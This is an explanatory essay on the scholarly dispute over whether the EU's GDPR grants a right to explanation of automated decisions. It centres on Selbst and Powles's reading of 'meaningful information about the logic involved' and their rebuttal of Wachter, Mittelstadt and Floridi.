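# Selbst and Powles on the Right to Explanation in the GDPR

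## The GDPR text and the two papers that began the dispute

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles, both scholars of law and technology, argued in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to an explanation when a computer system alone makes an important decision about them, such as refusing them a loan. That year Selbst worked at the Data & Society Research Institute in New York and at Yale's Information Society Project, and Powles held posts at Cornell Tech, New York University and St John's College, Cambridge. The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016 and has applied it since May 2018.

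The question mattered because a machine-learning system derives its rules from past data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, and even its builders may be unable to say why it gave a particular answer. If the GDPR requires an explanation, a bank that cannot give one has to change its system or stop using it for such decisions. Supervisory authorities can fine the bank up to 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for infringing people's rights. If the GDPR does not require an explanation, a rejected applicant may learn little more than that a system made the decision.

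Goodman and Flaxman began the dispute with *EU Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2016), in which they told machine-learning researchers that the new law would create such a right. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi answered in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017) that it would not, and Selbst and Powles replied to both papers.

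### The provisions

In the European Union's GDPR, the data subject is the person whose data an organisation processes, and the controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Articles 13(2)(f), 14(2)(g) and 15(1)(h) use the same wording to oblige the controller to disclose the existence of automated decision-making covered by Article 22 and, "at least in those cases", to give "meaningful information about the logic involved". The controller must also describe "the significance and the envisaged consequences" of the processing for the data subject. The dispute over a right to explanation is mostly about the phrase about logic and when the controller must give the information.

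That moment differs from article to article. Article 13 covers data that the controller collects directly from the person, for example on an application form. The controller must provide the information when it obtains the data, without being asked. Article 14 covers data from other sources. The controller must again provide the information unasked, within a reasonable period and no later than a month after obtaining the data, or sooner if it contacts the person or passes the data on before then. Under Article 15, the right of access, the data subject has to ask. The article sets no time limit for asking, so a person can do so even after an unfavorable decision.

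Article 22 marks out the decisions in question. Its first paragraph gives the data subject a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for her or "similarly significantly affects" her. A bank's automatic refusal of an online credit application is the standard example of such a solely automated decision. The second paragraph lifts the restriction in three situations:

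- the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the controller;
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards of its own;
- the person has explicitly consented.

In the contract and consent cases, the third paragraph requires the controller to adopt suitable safeguards, which must at least allow the data subject to have a human intervene, to express her point of view and to contest the decision. The fourth paragraph forbids controllers to base any of the permitted decisions on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law serving a substantial public interest allows it. Safeguards are required in both cases.

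None of these articles contains the word "explanation". It appears in Recital 71, a passage of the preamble that repeats the safeguards of Article 22(3). Under the recital, the data subject should also have the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment".

Recitals are the numbered statements that open an EU law and give the reasons for it. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they are not binding on their own. The EU Court of Justice held in *Casa Fleischhandels* (Case 215/88), which Wachter and colleagues quote, that a recital may "cast light on the interpretation" of a rule but "cannot in itself constitute such a rule". In *Nilsson* (Case C-162/97), the same court held that a preamble has "no binding legal force" and cannot justify departing from the provisions that follow it. A judge may therefore use Recital 71 to choose between two meanings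 that an article's words allow, but not to add a duty that the article leaves out. The recital's influence thus depends largely on whether "suitable measures" in Article 22(3) or "meaningful information" in Articles 13 to 15 is open to more than one meaning.

### Goodman and Flaxman's claim

Bryce Goodman of the Oxford Internet Institute and Seth Flaxman of Oxford's statistics department wrote their paper, a short explainer for a technical audience, for a workshop on interpretable machine learning in New York. Much of it concerned discrimination. It became famous for the claim in its abstract that the law would create a "right to explanation", which would let users ask why an algorithm had made a particular decision about them.

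Goodman and Flaxman made their legal argument in a few lines. They observed that the article on automated decisions calls for safeguards but specifies only human intervention, so they looked to the recitals for more and found a right to an explanation of the decision. Elsewhere in the paper they acknowledged that the preamble "is not itself law". They were also working from a text of 8 April 2016 that they described as not yet final. The rule they reproduced as the GDPR's "Article 11" does not match the adopted rule, Article 22. The text they reproduced requires member states to legislate, as a directive would, and contains no right to contest a decision.

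Goodman and Flaxman gave the claim a stronger basis when they revised their paper. They now based the right to explanation on the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" in Articles 13 and 14, and cited Recital 71 for its language on discrimination instead. Selbst and Powles point out that Goodman and Flaxman did not discuss the identical phrase in Article 15.

Goodman and Flaxman gave more attention to what an explanation would have to contain. Following the researcher Jenna Burrell, they named three obstacles: companies conceal their methods, most people lack the training to read code, and the mathematics of a model with very many variables does not resemble human reasoning. They thought the GDPR partly addressed the first through its notification duties and addressed the second by requiring plain language, while the third was a problem for engineers. They said an adequate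 explanation would at least show how the inputs relate to the predictions, so that a person could learn whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan to a member of a minority, or which features count most. This is fairly easy for a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It is much harder for a neural network, where many learned weights act on one another. They warned that the GDPR could "require a complete overhaul of standard and widely used algorithmic techniques", but called the challenges "good problems to have".

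Others soon made the same claim about the law. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues listed the press, the British data protection regulator, a House of Commons committee and a European Parliament committee among those who had made it.

### The case that no such right exists

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, all then at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in London, began by distinguishing two kinds of explanation of automated decisions. An explanation of *system functionality* describes how the system works in general, including its criteria, decision tree, purpose and expected effects. An explanation of a *specific decision* gives the reasons for that decision, such as the weight the system attached to each fact about one applicant. They also distinguished explanations given before a decision (*ex ante*) from those given afterwards (*ex post*). They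 argued that an *ex ante* explanation can only concern system functionality, because nobody can know the reasons for a decision that has not been made, while an *ex post* explanation can cover both.

They illustrated this with credit scoring. Before scoring an applicant, the company can tell her what types of data the system considers, what the score is for and how lenders may use it, for instance to set her interest rate. After scoring her, the company can give her the same information, along with her score, which of her data it took into account and how much weight it gave each item. The press and others had announced a right to an ex post explanation of specific decisions, and Wachter and colleagues deny that this right exists.

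They conceded here, though readers often miss it, that people can in principle predict specific outcomes in advance if a model is simple or linear and the controller discloses it fully. Suppose a lender publishes a rule that deducts a fixed number of points for every missed payment. An applicant can then compute her own result before she applies, so she already knows the reasons for the specific decision from a description of system functionality. For such models the two categories overlap, a point Selbst and Powles later argued forcefully.

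Wachter and colleagues then looked for the right in three parts of the GDPR.

Article 22(3) lists the minimum safeguards a controller must provide, and an explanation is not among them. Wachter and colleagues found this minimum unambiguous, so they saw no need to use Recital 71 to interpret it. They also argued that, under the rule of law, courts may interpret the scope of a right only if its existence is beyond doubt. Because every right of a data subject imposes a duty on some controller, they thought it would be unfair to fine a company for neglecting a duty that no article states. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale came to a similar view in *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018). They read Article 22 as chiefly a right to stop processing unless a human reviews the decision, and concluded that the article and the recital together "cannot firmly be said to mandate a right to explanation".

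The drafting history supports this reading of Article 22. The European Commission's 2012 proposal contained no right to explanation. In November 2013, a European Parliament report proposed adding one to the binding article on profiling, then Article 20. The December 2014 draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, placed the explanation in a recital instead. The final text, negotiated by the three institutions, includes it in Recital 71 but not in Article 22. Wachter and colleagues infer that the legislators left it out of the article on purpose. This inference is reasonable, but the drafting history is weaker evidence about Articles 13 to 15, since the rejected amendment concerned a different article.

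The same history explains the odd phrase "such assessment" in the recital. In the Parliament's draft, "such an assessment" referred back to a "human assessment", so the explanation would have followed a review by a person. The final recital mentions human intervention instead, which leaves unclear what "such assessment" refers to. Goodman and Flaxman added "algorithmic" in brackets when they quoted the phrase.

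Wachter and colleagues argued that the notification duties in Articles 13 and 14 do not create a right to explanation, because of what they called the timeline problem. The controller must provide the information when it collects the data, or within a month if it obtained the data elsewhere. It has not yet made a decision at that stage, so the notice can describe only system functionality. They granted that the one-month period in Article 14 introduces some ambiguity. They also noted that the two articles refer to paragraphs 1 and 4 of Article 22 but not to paragraph 3, which contains the safeguards. In their view, this rules out combining the notification duties with the safeguards to produce a right to explanation.

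Article 15, the right of access, was harder for Wachter and colleagues because a data subject can invoke it after the decision. They relied first on its wording. "Envisaged consequences" refers to the future, and the German version uses *angestrebten Auswirkungen*, intended effects, which a controller can state without mentioning any one person's outcome. Articles 13 and 14 also contain the same sentence. They argued that legislators who wanted Article 15 to cover specific decisions would be strange to write "logic involved" there and "an explanation of the decision reached" in Recital 71. They admitted that semantics alone could not settle the point.

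So Wachter and colleagues turned to the GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive that gave people a right to "knowledge of the logic involved" in automatic processing. Each member state wrote its own law to implement the directive. Courts had rarely ruled on the phrase in more than twenty years, but most of the national practice they found covered only system functionality. In France and Britain, controllers had to disclose the factors they considered but not the exact weight of each. German law gave people a right to the main reasons for an unfavourable decision under one provision and to the "logical structure" of the processing under another. The first provision would have been superfluous if the "logical structure" had already included those reasons.

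The German courts also protected trade secrets strongly. In 2014 the Federal Court of Justice allowed SCHUFA, a credit bureau, to withhold its scoring formula, including the weights and the comparison groups. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that this ruling is weaker support than it looks, because the court found that a human had made the actual decision and so never ruled on how much of the logic SCHUFA had to disclose. In Austria, by contrast, the data protection commission once stated that the right could extend to the criteria and their weighting, subject to trade secrets, although it was commenting on a request the applicant had not made.

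Wachter and colleagues concluded that the GDPR grants a limited "right to be informed" about the existence of automated decision-making and system functionality. Controllers could limit it further by invoking trade secrets, although Recital 63 does not let them refuse all information on that ground. The right would also reach few decisions, because Article 22 covers only those "based solely" on automated processing, and Wachter and colleagues feared that a company might escape it by giving an employee a nominal role. They called the absence of a meaningful right to explanation a "critical gap", and their first recommendation was to add one to Article 22(3).

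They wrote that a right to explanation of specific decisions could still arise if national parliaments enacted one, controllers offered it voluntarily, or courts found it in the existing text. They thought courts were the most likely source. A court might hold that a person cannot contest a decision she does not understand, and so read a right to explanation into the safeguards of Article 22(3). Or it might find one in the words "logic involved" in Article 15. They judged this second outcome "plausible (but unlikely)", and the EU Court of Justice reached it in February 2025.

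## How Selbst and Powles find the right in the text

Selbst and Powles find the right to explanation in the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" in Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR. Most earlier discussion had focused on the safeguards in Article 22(3) and on Recital 71, which they considered the wrong place to start. In their view, a company has to explain its decision-making to a person in order to give her meaningful information about how it decides her case. They consider the content of this duty more important than whether it is called a right to explanation, so most of their argument is about the word "meaningful".

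Selbst and Powles set two questions aside. One is when Article 22 applies. If courts read "solely" or "similarly significantly affects" narrowly, few people will be able to claim an explanation. Selbst and Powles doubt that token human involvement would be enough to escape the rules, as Wachter and colleagues feared, because the provisions would then have almost no purpose. They cite draft guidelines from the Article 29 Working Party, which then represented Europe's data protection authorities. The guidelines called for oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. But Selbst and Powles think the question of when Article 22 applies concerns who has the right, not what the right contains, and they leave it to legislators, authorities and courts.

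Selbst and Powles discuss only what the law requires, not whether engineers can supply the explanations. They accept that the law may rule out systems that nobody can explain well enough, so the difficulty of explaining a neural network is no argument against their reading, although it may make compliance expensive.

### The supporting role of Article 22

Article 22(3) introduces its three safeguards with the words "at least", so the list is open. The article gives no examples of safeguards for decisions that EU or national law authorises or for decisions based on sensitive data. Recital 71 proposes both an explanation and "specific information" for the data subject. Selbst and Powles conclude that the article neither grants nor excludes a right to explanation, and they write that the right "cannot be derived from Article 22 itself".

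Selbst and Powles think Article 22 nevertheless supports their reading of Articles 13 to 15. The only definite thing a court can learn from it about the safeguards in general is that they are meant to protect the person's rights, freedoms and interests, and Selbst and Powles think the information duties have the same purpose. They also expect courts to use Recital 71 to interpret the articles, which *Casa Fleischhandels* allows for a word as open as "meaningful".

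The shared purpose is weak evidence, because almost every right in the GDPR exists to protect people's rights and interests. The right to contest a decision is a better link. Wachter and colleagues had foreseen that a court might derive a right to explanation from it. Selbst and Powles instead derive the duty to inform from Articles 13 to 15 and use the right to contest to judge how much information is enough, so it matters much less that Article 22(3) does not contain the word "explanation".

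### What makes information meaningful

Selbst and Powles make four observations about "meaningful information". The first, which they believe has to be true, is that the information must be meaningful to the data subject. They describe the other three as open to interpretation, but argue that the right should be treated this way if it is to have the effect suggested by the GDPR's general strengthening of data protection.

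Articles 13 to 15 set out the data subject's rights, so the information must make sense to her, and she presumably has no technical training. A bank that sent a refused applicant its source code, or the thousands of numerical weights in a neural network, would be describing the logic accurately but in a form she could not understand. This is hard to dispute, especially since Article 12 requires controllers to communicate intelligibly.

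Selbst and Powles next apply a functional test, under which information is meaningful if it enables the person to do something, such as contest the decision. Suppose a bank tells a refused applicant only that its system considers income, payment history and length of employment. She cannot tell what went wrong. If the bank adds that two missed payments in March led to the refusal, she can reply that she made the payments, or that the bank has confused her with someone else. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment, describes a similar standard, that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

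Selbst and Powles chose this test after considering two reasons for valuing explanations. An explanation has instrumental value if it helps a person do something else, such as correct an error. It has intrinsic value if receiving it is good in itself, as part of being an autonomous person. Selbst and Powles connect the intrinsic value with people's need for control over their lives and with the fear of ending up in a Franz Kafka novel.

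Selbst and Powles consider both values important but prefer to rely on the instrumental one because it is easier to measure. A judge can ask whether a person could have contested a decision with the information she received. It is much harder to say how much information her autonomy requires, and the answer probably differs from person to person. They also worry that a vague appeal to autonomy might lose when a company refuses disclosure to protect its trade secrets, which are concrete, well-established interests that companies defend fiercely. A company might even offer what they call an "autonomy placebo", telling people just enough that they do not feel entirely powerless, for example that it examines features X, Y and Z to determine an outcome.

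So their preference is practical, and someone who only wants to understand a decision loses less by it than one might expect. She cannot know whether she has grounds to contest the decision until she has the information, so the controller has to give it to her whether or not she plans to contest it.

A controller could still make the functional test easy to pass by choosing an undemanding action. Selbst and Powles therefore propose that the information must at least enable the person to exercise her rights under the GDPR and human rights law. In their example, she should understand the decision well enough to determine whether she could bring a discrimination claim. They base this minimum on Article 5, which requires fair and transparent processing, and Article 12, which requires controllers to facilitate the exercise of data subjects' rights.

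Finally, Selbst and Powles observe that the requirement should be flexible about method. They oppose, for instance, a fixed rule that the controller must name the principal factors behind each decision, because it could prevent beneficial uses of neural networks that a controller can usefully explain in some other way. Selbst later returned to this problem with Solon Barocas, an information scientist at Cornell University, in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018). They imagine a lender that adds up points for eight factors and refuses an applicant who falls one point short. The lender may be unable to single out a few of the factors as the main reasons. The applicant learns more if the lender tells her what the eight factors are, that each earns points and that she missed by one.

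Selbst and Barocas suggest that in some cases a controller would have to disclose its whole model, while in others it could offer a tool that shows how the result changes when a person changes their details. They warn that such a tool can mislead if the model is complex, because people tend to infer a simple rule from the few examples they try.

Selbst and Powles find more support for flexibility in other language versions of the GDPR. Where the English text has "meaningful", the German has *aussagekräftige*, which roughly means informative or telling. The French *informations utiles* and the Dutch *nuttige informatie* both mean useful information. Selbst and Powles find ideas of utility, reliability and understandability in these versions, and think a flexible and functional approach is most appropriate because these ideas are related but not identical.

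All language versions of an EU law are equally authentic, so a court cannot simply prefer the English one. The French and Dutch wordings seem to support the functional test even more than they support flexibility, since useful information must be useful for some purpose. The German wording is weaker evidence for the test, because a statement can be informative without enabling anyone to act. Wachter and colleagues had also relied on the German version when interpreting the phrase about envisaged consequences, so comparing languages does not always favour the same side.

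### Two readings of "envisaged consequences"

Selbst and Powles see two ways to read the words "the significance and the envisaged consequences" in Articles 13 to 15. The words may state a separate requirement to explain what the controller does with the result. A lender would then explain how its system assesses applicants, and add that the assessment determines whether it grants a loan and at what interest rate. Or the words may qualify the preceding phrase about logic. The lender would then have to explain how the system treats a particular applicant, given her data, and a description that fits every applicant would not be enough.

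A duty to explain how each applicant was treated would go further than the requirement that information be meaningful to her. A general description can be meaningful if she can apply it to her own case, but under the individual reading she would always receive a tailored explanation. Selbst and Powles stay neutral, citing lack of space, and make no claim about the full extent of the right.

The individual reading would give people an explanation of specific decisions directly from the text, which is the right that Wachter and colleagues said does not exist. Because Selbst and Powles stay neutral between the individual and general readings, they need the further argument that anyone who can explain a system in general can usually explain its individual decisions too. Selbst seems to have leaned towards the general reading a year later, when he and Barocas wrote that the explanation of logic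 in the GDPR concerns how the model operates in general and not a particular outcome.

Recital 63 in the preamble, which concerns the right of access, slightly favours explanations of past decisions. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Edwards and Veale point out that it mentions the "consequences" of processing without the word "envisaged". This weakens the argument that Article 15 is only about the future, although they add that an article normally takes precedence over a recital.

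### Objections to the functional test

Edwards and Veale doubt that individual explanations are a good remedy for the harm algorithms do, and they object that people may gain little from a right to explanation. But they do not deny that the right exists. They called Article 22 and Recital 71 "shaky foundations" for it, but thought that Article 15 seemed to promise an explanation after the decision, "despite some textual quibbles". They even argued that the words "at least" could extend Article 15(1)(h) to decisions that are only partly automated.

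One reason is that many people want a different remedy. In *Google Spain* (2014), Mario Costeja González asked Google to remove a link to an old newspaper page about a debt he had long ago repaid. He won, and apparently had no interest in why Google's algorithm ranked the page so highly. Edwards and Veale accept that an explanation may help someone overturn a refusal of credit. The functional test works well there because the person can use the explanation to change the result. It helps little if the person's harm is already complete or they have no decision to contest.

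Another reason is that data protection law gives rights to individuals, while algorithms often harm groups. Edwards and Veale discuss a 2013 study in which the Harvard researcher Latanya Sweeney searched for 2,184 racially associated names on two websites. On one of them, names associated with Black people were 25 per cent more likely to produce an advertisement suggesting an arrest record. Sweeney found the pattern by comparing many names, and no single person could have seen it in their own results. It is also unclear whether one such advertisement affects anyone significantly enough to fall under Article 22. This part of the objection concerns how far the right reaches, a question Selbst and Powles had left open.

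Edwards and Veale see some promise in explanations built around a particular person's data. They cite experiments in which people completed tasks much better with such explanations than with general descriptions of a model, even when both contained the same amount of information. But engineers often explain one case by building a simpler model that imitates the complex one near that case, and the simplification can leave out unusual people. Someone who receives a surprising result may be unusual in this way, so the people most likely to ask for an explanation may get the worst ones. Edwards and Veale acknowledge that nobody had yet tested this. Under the functional test, an explanation that fails an unusual applicant is not meaningful to her, so the controller has not done its duty. The problem therefore makes the duty harder to fulfil, but it does not show that there is no duty.

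Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, go further and call explainable AI, which adds explanations to models too complex for people to follow, "fool's gold". They think it is of very little use to policymakers who want transparency, and they prefer models that people can interpret directly, where these are suitable, even if they are somewhat less accurate. If Babic and Cohen are right, a court that lets controllers choose their method should check that the explanation describes how the system really works, because a person who relies on a misleading explanation to contest a decision will contest the wrong thing.

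Edwards and Veale's most general worry is what they call the "transparency fallacy". They compare explanations to online consent, where people tick a box to accept terms they have not read and the law treats them as having agreed. Most people lack the time, money and expertise to use an explanation, so a right to one may create the impression of control without providing any. In *Enslaving the Algorithm* they added that meaningful information is technically easier to provide than many people think, and that this makes the fallacy worse. Selbst and Powles have no full answer to this. Their test is whether a person could act on the information, and a controller can pass it even if almost nobody has the means to do so.

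Selbst and Barocas identify a different limit. They call a model inscrutable if people cannot understand its rules even when they can inspect them, and nonintuitive if people can understand the rules but have no intuitive sense of why they hold. They mention a finding that employees who installed a web browser that did not come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. An employer can easily state a hiring rule based on this finding, but a rejected applicant cannot tell whether the rule is reasonable. Information about the logic makes a model less inscrutable, but it does not explain why the model has those rules.

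This creates a difficulty for Selbst and Powles's own example of discrimination. An explanation of the logic exposes a rule that is objectionable on its face. But a rule that looks neutral can put one group at a much greater disadvantage than others, which American lawyers call disparate impact and EU lawyers call indirect discrimination. Whether it does depends on how common the relevant characteristics are in each group, and the applicant cannot learn that from the rule. Selbst and Barocas write that predicting disparate impact from the rule is "little more than guesswork".

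If so, information about the logic will often not meet Selbst and Powles's threshold. To meet it, the controller would have to add figures on how results differ between groups, and the words "about the logic involved" probably do not cover such figures. A court could instead lower the threshold and require only enough information for the applicant to recognise grounds for suspicion.

Selbst and Barocas also criticise explanations that only help people get a better result next time. Some scholars had proposed telling people the smallest change in their circumstances that would have altered the outcome, such as a slightly higher income. Selbst and Barocas see value in this, but object that it takes the rules for granted and shifts responsibility for bad outcomes from the designers to the people affected. Selbst and Powles largely avoid this criticism because they emphasise contesting the decision.

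None of this counts against the existence of the right. Selbst and Barocas repeat the functional test as Selbst's own position and leave the debate over its legal basis to others. They propose that developers document their choices, including what they set out to predict, which data they used and which alternatives they rejected. They imagine Black applicants suing a lender that scores people partly on social media data. The engineer can say only that these data matter because they predict default. The records might show that her team had tested the model without the social media data and found a larger disparity between groups.

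Edwards and Veale also favour scrutiny of whole systems, because it does not depend on individuals. Both pairs point to Article 35 of the GDPR, which requires controllers to carry out impact assessments when processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk. But controllers do not have to publish these assessments, so a refused applicant would still need her own right to information in order to contest the decision.

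## Their rebuttal of the claim that no right exists

Selbst and Powles spend the second half of their paper on the two papers that began the dispute, mostly on the one by Wachter and colleagues. They argue that Wachter and colleagues define the right to explanation too narrowly, and deny that it exists by using distinctions that fit neither machine-learning systems nor the text of the GDPR.

### The charge of a narrowed definition

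The title of Wachter and colleagues' paper flatly denies that a right to explanation exists. In the introduction, they deny only a right to an explanation of specific decisions "of the type currently imagined elsewhere in public discourse", and they accept a limited right to an explanation of system functionality. Selbst and Powles answer that a limited right to explanation is still a right to explanation. They think Wachter and colleagues should have responded to a confused public debate by saying that explanation is more complicated than people assumed, rather than narrowing the idea "into a straw man to knock down". They also dislike the new name, "right to be informed", because it sounds weaker than a right to explanation, although Wachter and colleagues describe it as one.

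Selbst and Powles had a practical reason to care about names. They found it "almost impossible to imagine" that the defendant in the first court case on these provisions would not cite the title of the paper they were rebutting to evade or dilute the duty to give meaningful information. A lawyer short of time could cite that paper for a claim that its authors do not defend.

The charge of inconsistency is fair, but the straw man charge is less fair, because Wachter and colleagues were answering the claim in Goodman and Flaxman's abstract, which did concern individual decisions. They also stated their narrower target in the introduction, so Selbst and Powles's word "disingenuous" seems too harsh. The worry about labels has proved more justified. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), a paper on credit scoring, still describes scholars as divided between a very limited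 "right to be informed" and a full "right to explanation".

Selbst and Powles discuss Goodman and Flaxman more briefly. They think Goodman and Flaxman asserted the right without defending it or saying how it would work. But they notice that the paper mentions individual decisions only in its abstract. In the body, Goodman and Flaxman ask for explanations of the system as a whole, such as an account of how inputs relate to predictions. So even the paper that started the dispute did not clearly claim the narrow right that Wachter and colleagues set out to refute.

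### The determinism argument

Wachter and colleagues' position makes sense only if a controller can usefully explain its system without explaining individual decisions. Selbst and Powles doubted that it can, and they were concerned that other scholars, including Edwards and Veale, had begun to rely on the distinction between the two kinds of explanation.

Selbst and Powles argue that a machine-learning model, once built, is generally deterministic, so the same inputs produce the same output until someone changes the model. The output may be a probability, such as a 12 per cent risk of default, but an applicant with the same data will get 12 per cent every time. A complete account of the system, together with a person's data, is therefore enough to work out that person's result.

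Take an invented lender that uses this rule:

score = 50 + 3 × (years at the address) − 15 × (missed payments) + 10 (if employed)

The lender lends to anyone who scores 60 or more. An employed applicant who has lived at her address for two years and missed one payment scores 50 + 6 − 15 + 10 = 51, so it refuses her.

If the lender gives her the full rule, she can work out the 51 herself. She can also see that she would have scored 66 without the missed payment, so she has good reason to check that the lender recorded it correctly. If the lender had recorded one year too few at her address, correcting the mistake would add only 3 points and she would still fail. Although the rule is the same for every applicant, she can use it to see why she failed and which errors are worth disputing.

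Now suppose the lender tells her only that it considers length of residence, missed payments and employment. She can check these facts for errors, and Selbst and Powles accept that this has some value, but she cannot tell which facts mattered. If the penalty had been 5 points instead of 15, she would have scored 61 and passed, but the list of features would have been the same.

The lender might also disclose how important each feature is on average, which engineers can estimate by varying the inputs and observing the outputs. If only one applicant in fifty has missed a payment, the 15-point penalty averages 0.3 points per applicant, and a ranking by average effect would put missed payments near the bottom. Most applicants would learn something accurate about their own scores from this ranking, but it would mislead the rejected applicant, who lost 15 points and the loan because of a missed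 payment.

Selbst and Powles discuss unusual applicants because a ranking of factors by average importance looks like a counterexample to their argument. It explains the system but leaves some decisions unexplained. They answer that each data subject has a right to meaningful information, so a ranking that helps only typical applicants is not enough for an unusual one.

They also object to how Wachter and colleagues separate system functionality from specific decisions. Wachter and colleagues list decision trees under system functionality, but put the weights of features and "machine-defined case-specific decision rules" under specific decisions. Selbst and Powles reply that there are no such rules, because "the model is the model". In the example, the 15-point penalty applies to everyone and only the data are particular to the applicant. This is the strongest technical point in the rebuttal,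 because the lender knows its weights before anyone applies and could include them in an explanation given before the decision.

Selbst and Powles can imagine only one other exception, a system with a randomised output. If the lender draws lots among applicants who score between 50 and 59, nobody can say why an applicant with 51 lost and another applicant won. Selbst and Powles argue that the explanation is still complete, since a draw has no reasons to disclose. They suspect that Wachter and colleagues had such systems in mind when they named "complex probabilistic analytics" as an obstacle to explaining specific decisions. That is doubtful, because Wachter and colleagues cite Burrell's article on opacity at that point, and a model can be opaque without any randomness.

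Selbst and Powles acknowledge in a footnote that a use for randomised outputs might develop. Large language models have since made such outputs common. These models usually choose each word partly by chance, so the same application could get different answers if submitted twice. The reply about drawing lots is weaker here because chance affects every word, not just a final draw that the controller could describe separately.

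### Limits of the determinism argument

The lender's rule is a favourable example for Selbst and Powles because it is about as simple as a model can be, and Wachter and colleagues had already conceded the point for simple, fully disclosed models. Selbst and Powles do not mention this concession. Complex models and partial disclosure remain in dispute.

Controllers rarely disclose a complete account, and neither side thinks the GDPR requires one. The EU Court of Justice has since excluded the disclosure of in-depth technical information (*Dun & Bradstreet*). Even when a system is deterministic, an incomplete account of it may not explain an individual decision, as the feature list and the ranking show. Selbst and Powles close this gap with their functional test, which an account that leaves the decision unexplained would fail. They acknowledge that their conclusion holds "if one accepts the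 instrumental definition", so it depends mostly on how "meaningful" is defined. They accuse Wachter and colleagues of reaching conclusions that "almost entirely fall out of the framework they create", and a critic could say something similar about Selbst and Powles.

Selbst's later work supports a different part of the argument. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) examines explanations that highlight the features most relevant to a decision and withhold the rest. A controller can give these without disclosing its model, so they may well be a lighter burden than explaining the system. Selbst and Powles read Wachter and colleagues' case as assuming that explaining a specific decision is the heavier burden.

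Computing an output is also different from understanding it. A person could run her data through a neural network, get the same refusal and still have no idea why. Wachter and Mittelstadt, two of the original three Oxford authors, made a related point in late 2017 with Chris Russell of the University of Surrey. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, they observe that modern networks can have more than ten million parameters, while human working memory holds around seven items. They doubt that people could ever understand information about the logic of such a decision.

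Selbst and Powles partly anticipate this. They concede in a footnote that machine-learning systems are often not explainable at either level, and say they are asking only whether one level could be explainable without the other. This is a reasonable defence, but it means determinism does not help someone who was refused on the basis of an inexplicable network's output. She has to rely on their separate view that the law may forbid systems that nobody can explain well enough.

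### The attack on the timing distinction

Wachter and colleagues argued that a controller cannot explain a specific decision before making it. Selbst and Powles reply that processing the data and issuing the decision are separate steps. The lender can run the applicant's data through the model, obtain the 51 and explain it to her before refusing the loan. She could even do the sum herself, although they admit that she would probably need the whole model and that trade secrecy could prevent this. They add that none of the relevant articles specifies whether the information comes before or after a decision, and that only Recital 71, which accompanies Article 22, does so.

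This works when an online form gives the lender everything it needs at once, but often the form does not. The lender may still be waiting for a credit bureau's records when it collects the form, and at that point it has no score to explain.

The model may also change in the meantime. Suppose the penalty for a missed payment is 5 points when the applicant fills in the form, and the lender raises it to 15 before deciding. An accurate explanation of the model when she applied would have led her to expect 61 points and a loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommend that controllers produce explanations at the moment of decision or archive a copy of the model. The blog post *Right to explanation* also argues that controllers can explain specific decisions better after making them.

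Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell give a further reason to read Articles 13 and 14 as requiring only a general notice. A person needs the information before processing begins to decide whether to allow it, for example by refusing consent. An explanation of the result comes too late for that decision if the controller must process her data to produce it. This is a better argument than the claim that advance explanation is impossible, and Selbst and Powles' distinction between processing and decision does not answer it.

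The timing argument does not apply to Article 15, which a person can invoke after the decision. Selbst and Powles accuse Wachter and colleagues of deriving a limit from the timing of Articles 13 and 14 and then applying it to Article 15 because the wording is the same. They argue that if timing was the reason for the limit, the limit has no basis where the timing problem is absent. They are right, since the same words can require different information at different times. "Meaningful information about the logic involved" may mean a general description when the lender collects the form and an account of the 51 points after it has refused the loan.

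But the charge leaves out part of the opposing argument. Wachter and colleagues said that the timeline problem does not affect Article 15, and they read the article narrowly on other grounds, including the phrase "envisaged consequences" and the contrast with Recital 71. They thought the phrase would be incoherent if it applied after a decision. That seems wrong for credit scoring, where a low score can continue to affect later applications, but Selbst and Powles do not discuss this.

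Selbst and Powles cite the Article 29 Working Party's draft guidelines, under which a controller should already have provided the Article 15 information under Articles 13 and 14. They take this as support for giving specific explanations early. The guidance could equally mean that all three articles require only general information. They acknowledge in a footnote that the same draft describes Article 15 as "a more general form of oversight".

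### Drafting history, national law and the word "meaningful"

Wachter and colleagues inferred from the European Parliament's failed amendment that legislators deliberately kept an explanation out of Article 22. Selbst and Powles consider the history inconclusive. Negotiators made and rejected many proposals, and because they started from the 1995 Directive, a failure to agree on an addition need not mean that they opposed it. Selbst and Powles also suggest that Article 22(3) may omit some of the safeguards in Recital 71 because Articles 12 to 15 already covered them. This fits the text fairly well, since the two items missing from Article 22(3), "specific information" and an explanation, are both kinds of information. Selbst and Powles have no drafting document to support the suggestion, but they do not need the right to come from Article 22.

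Selbst and Powles dismiss the evidence from German and Austrian law because it consists of non-binding interpretations by "just two Member States" of seldom-used provisions that the GDPR has replaced. That count is too low, since Wachter and colleagues also described French and British practice. The objection is otherwise sound. National interpretations of an old directive cannot bind a court interpreting a new regulation with different words, and the Austrian evidence was mixed.

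The best part of their legal reply is the comparison between the wording of the GDPR and that of the Directive. The Directive gave people only "knowledge of the logic involved", and the GDPR adds the word "meaningful" and a mention of significance and consequences. They argue that legislators must have wanted "meaningful" to have some effect, and that Wachter and colleagues never substantively analyse what it means. Selbst and Powles also point to new rights to contest a decision and to obtain human intervention, and to stronger transparency duties in Articles 5 and 12.

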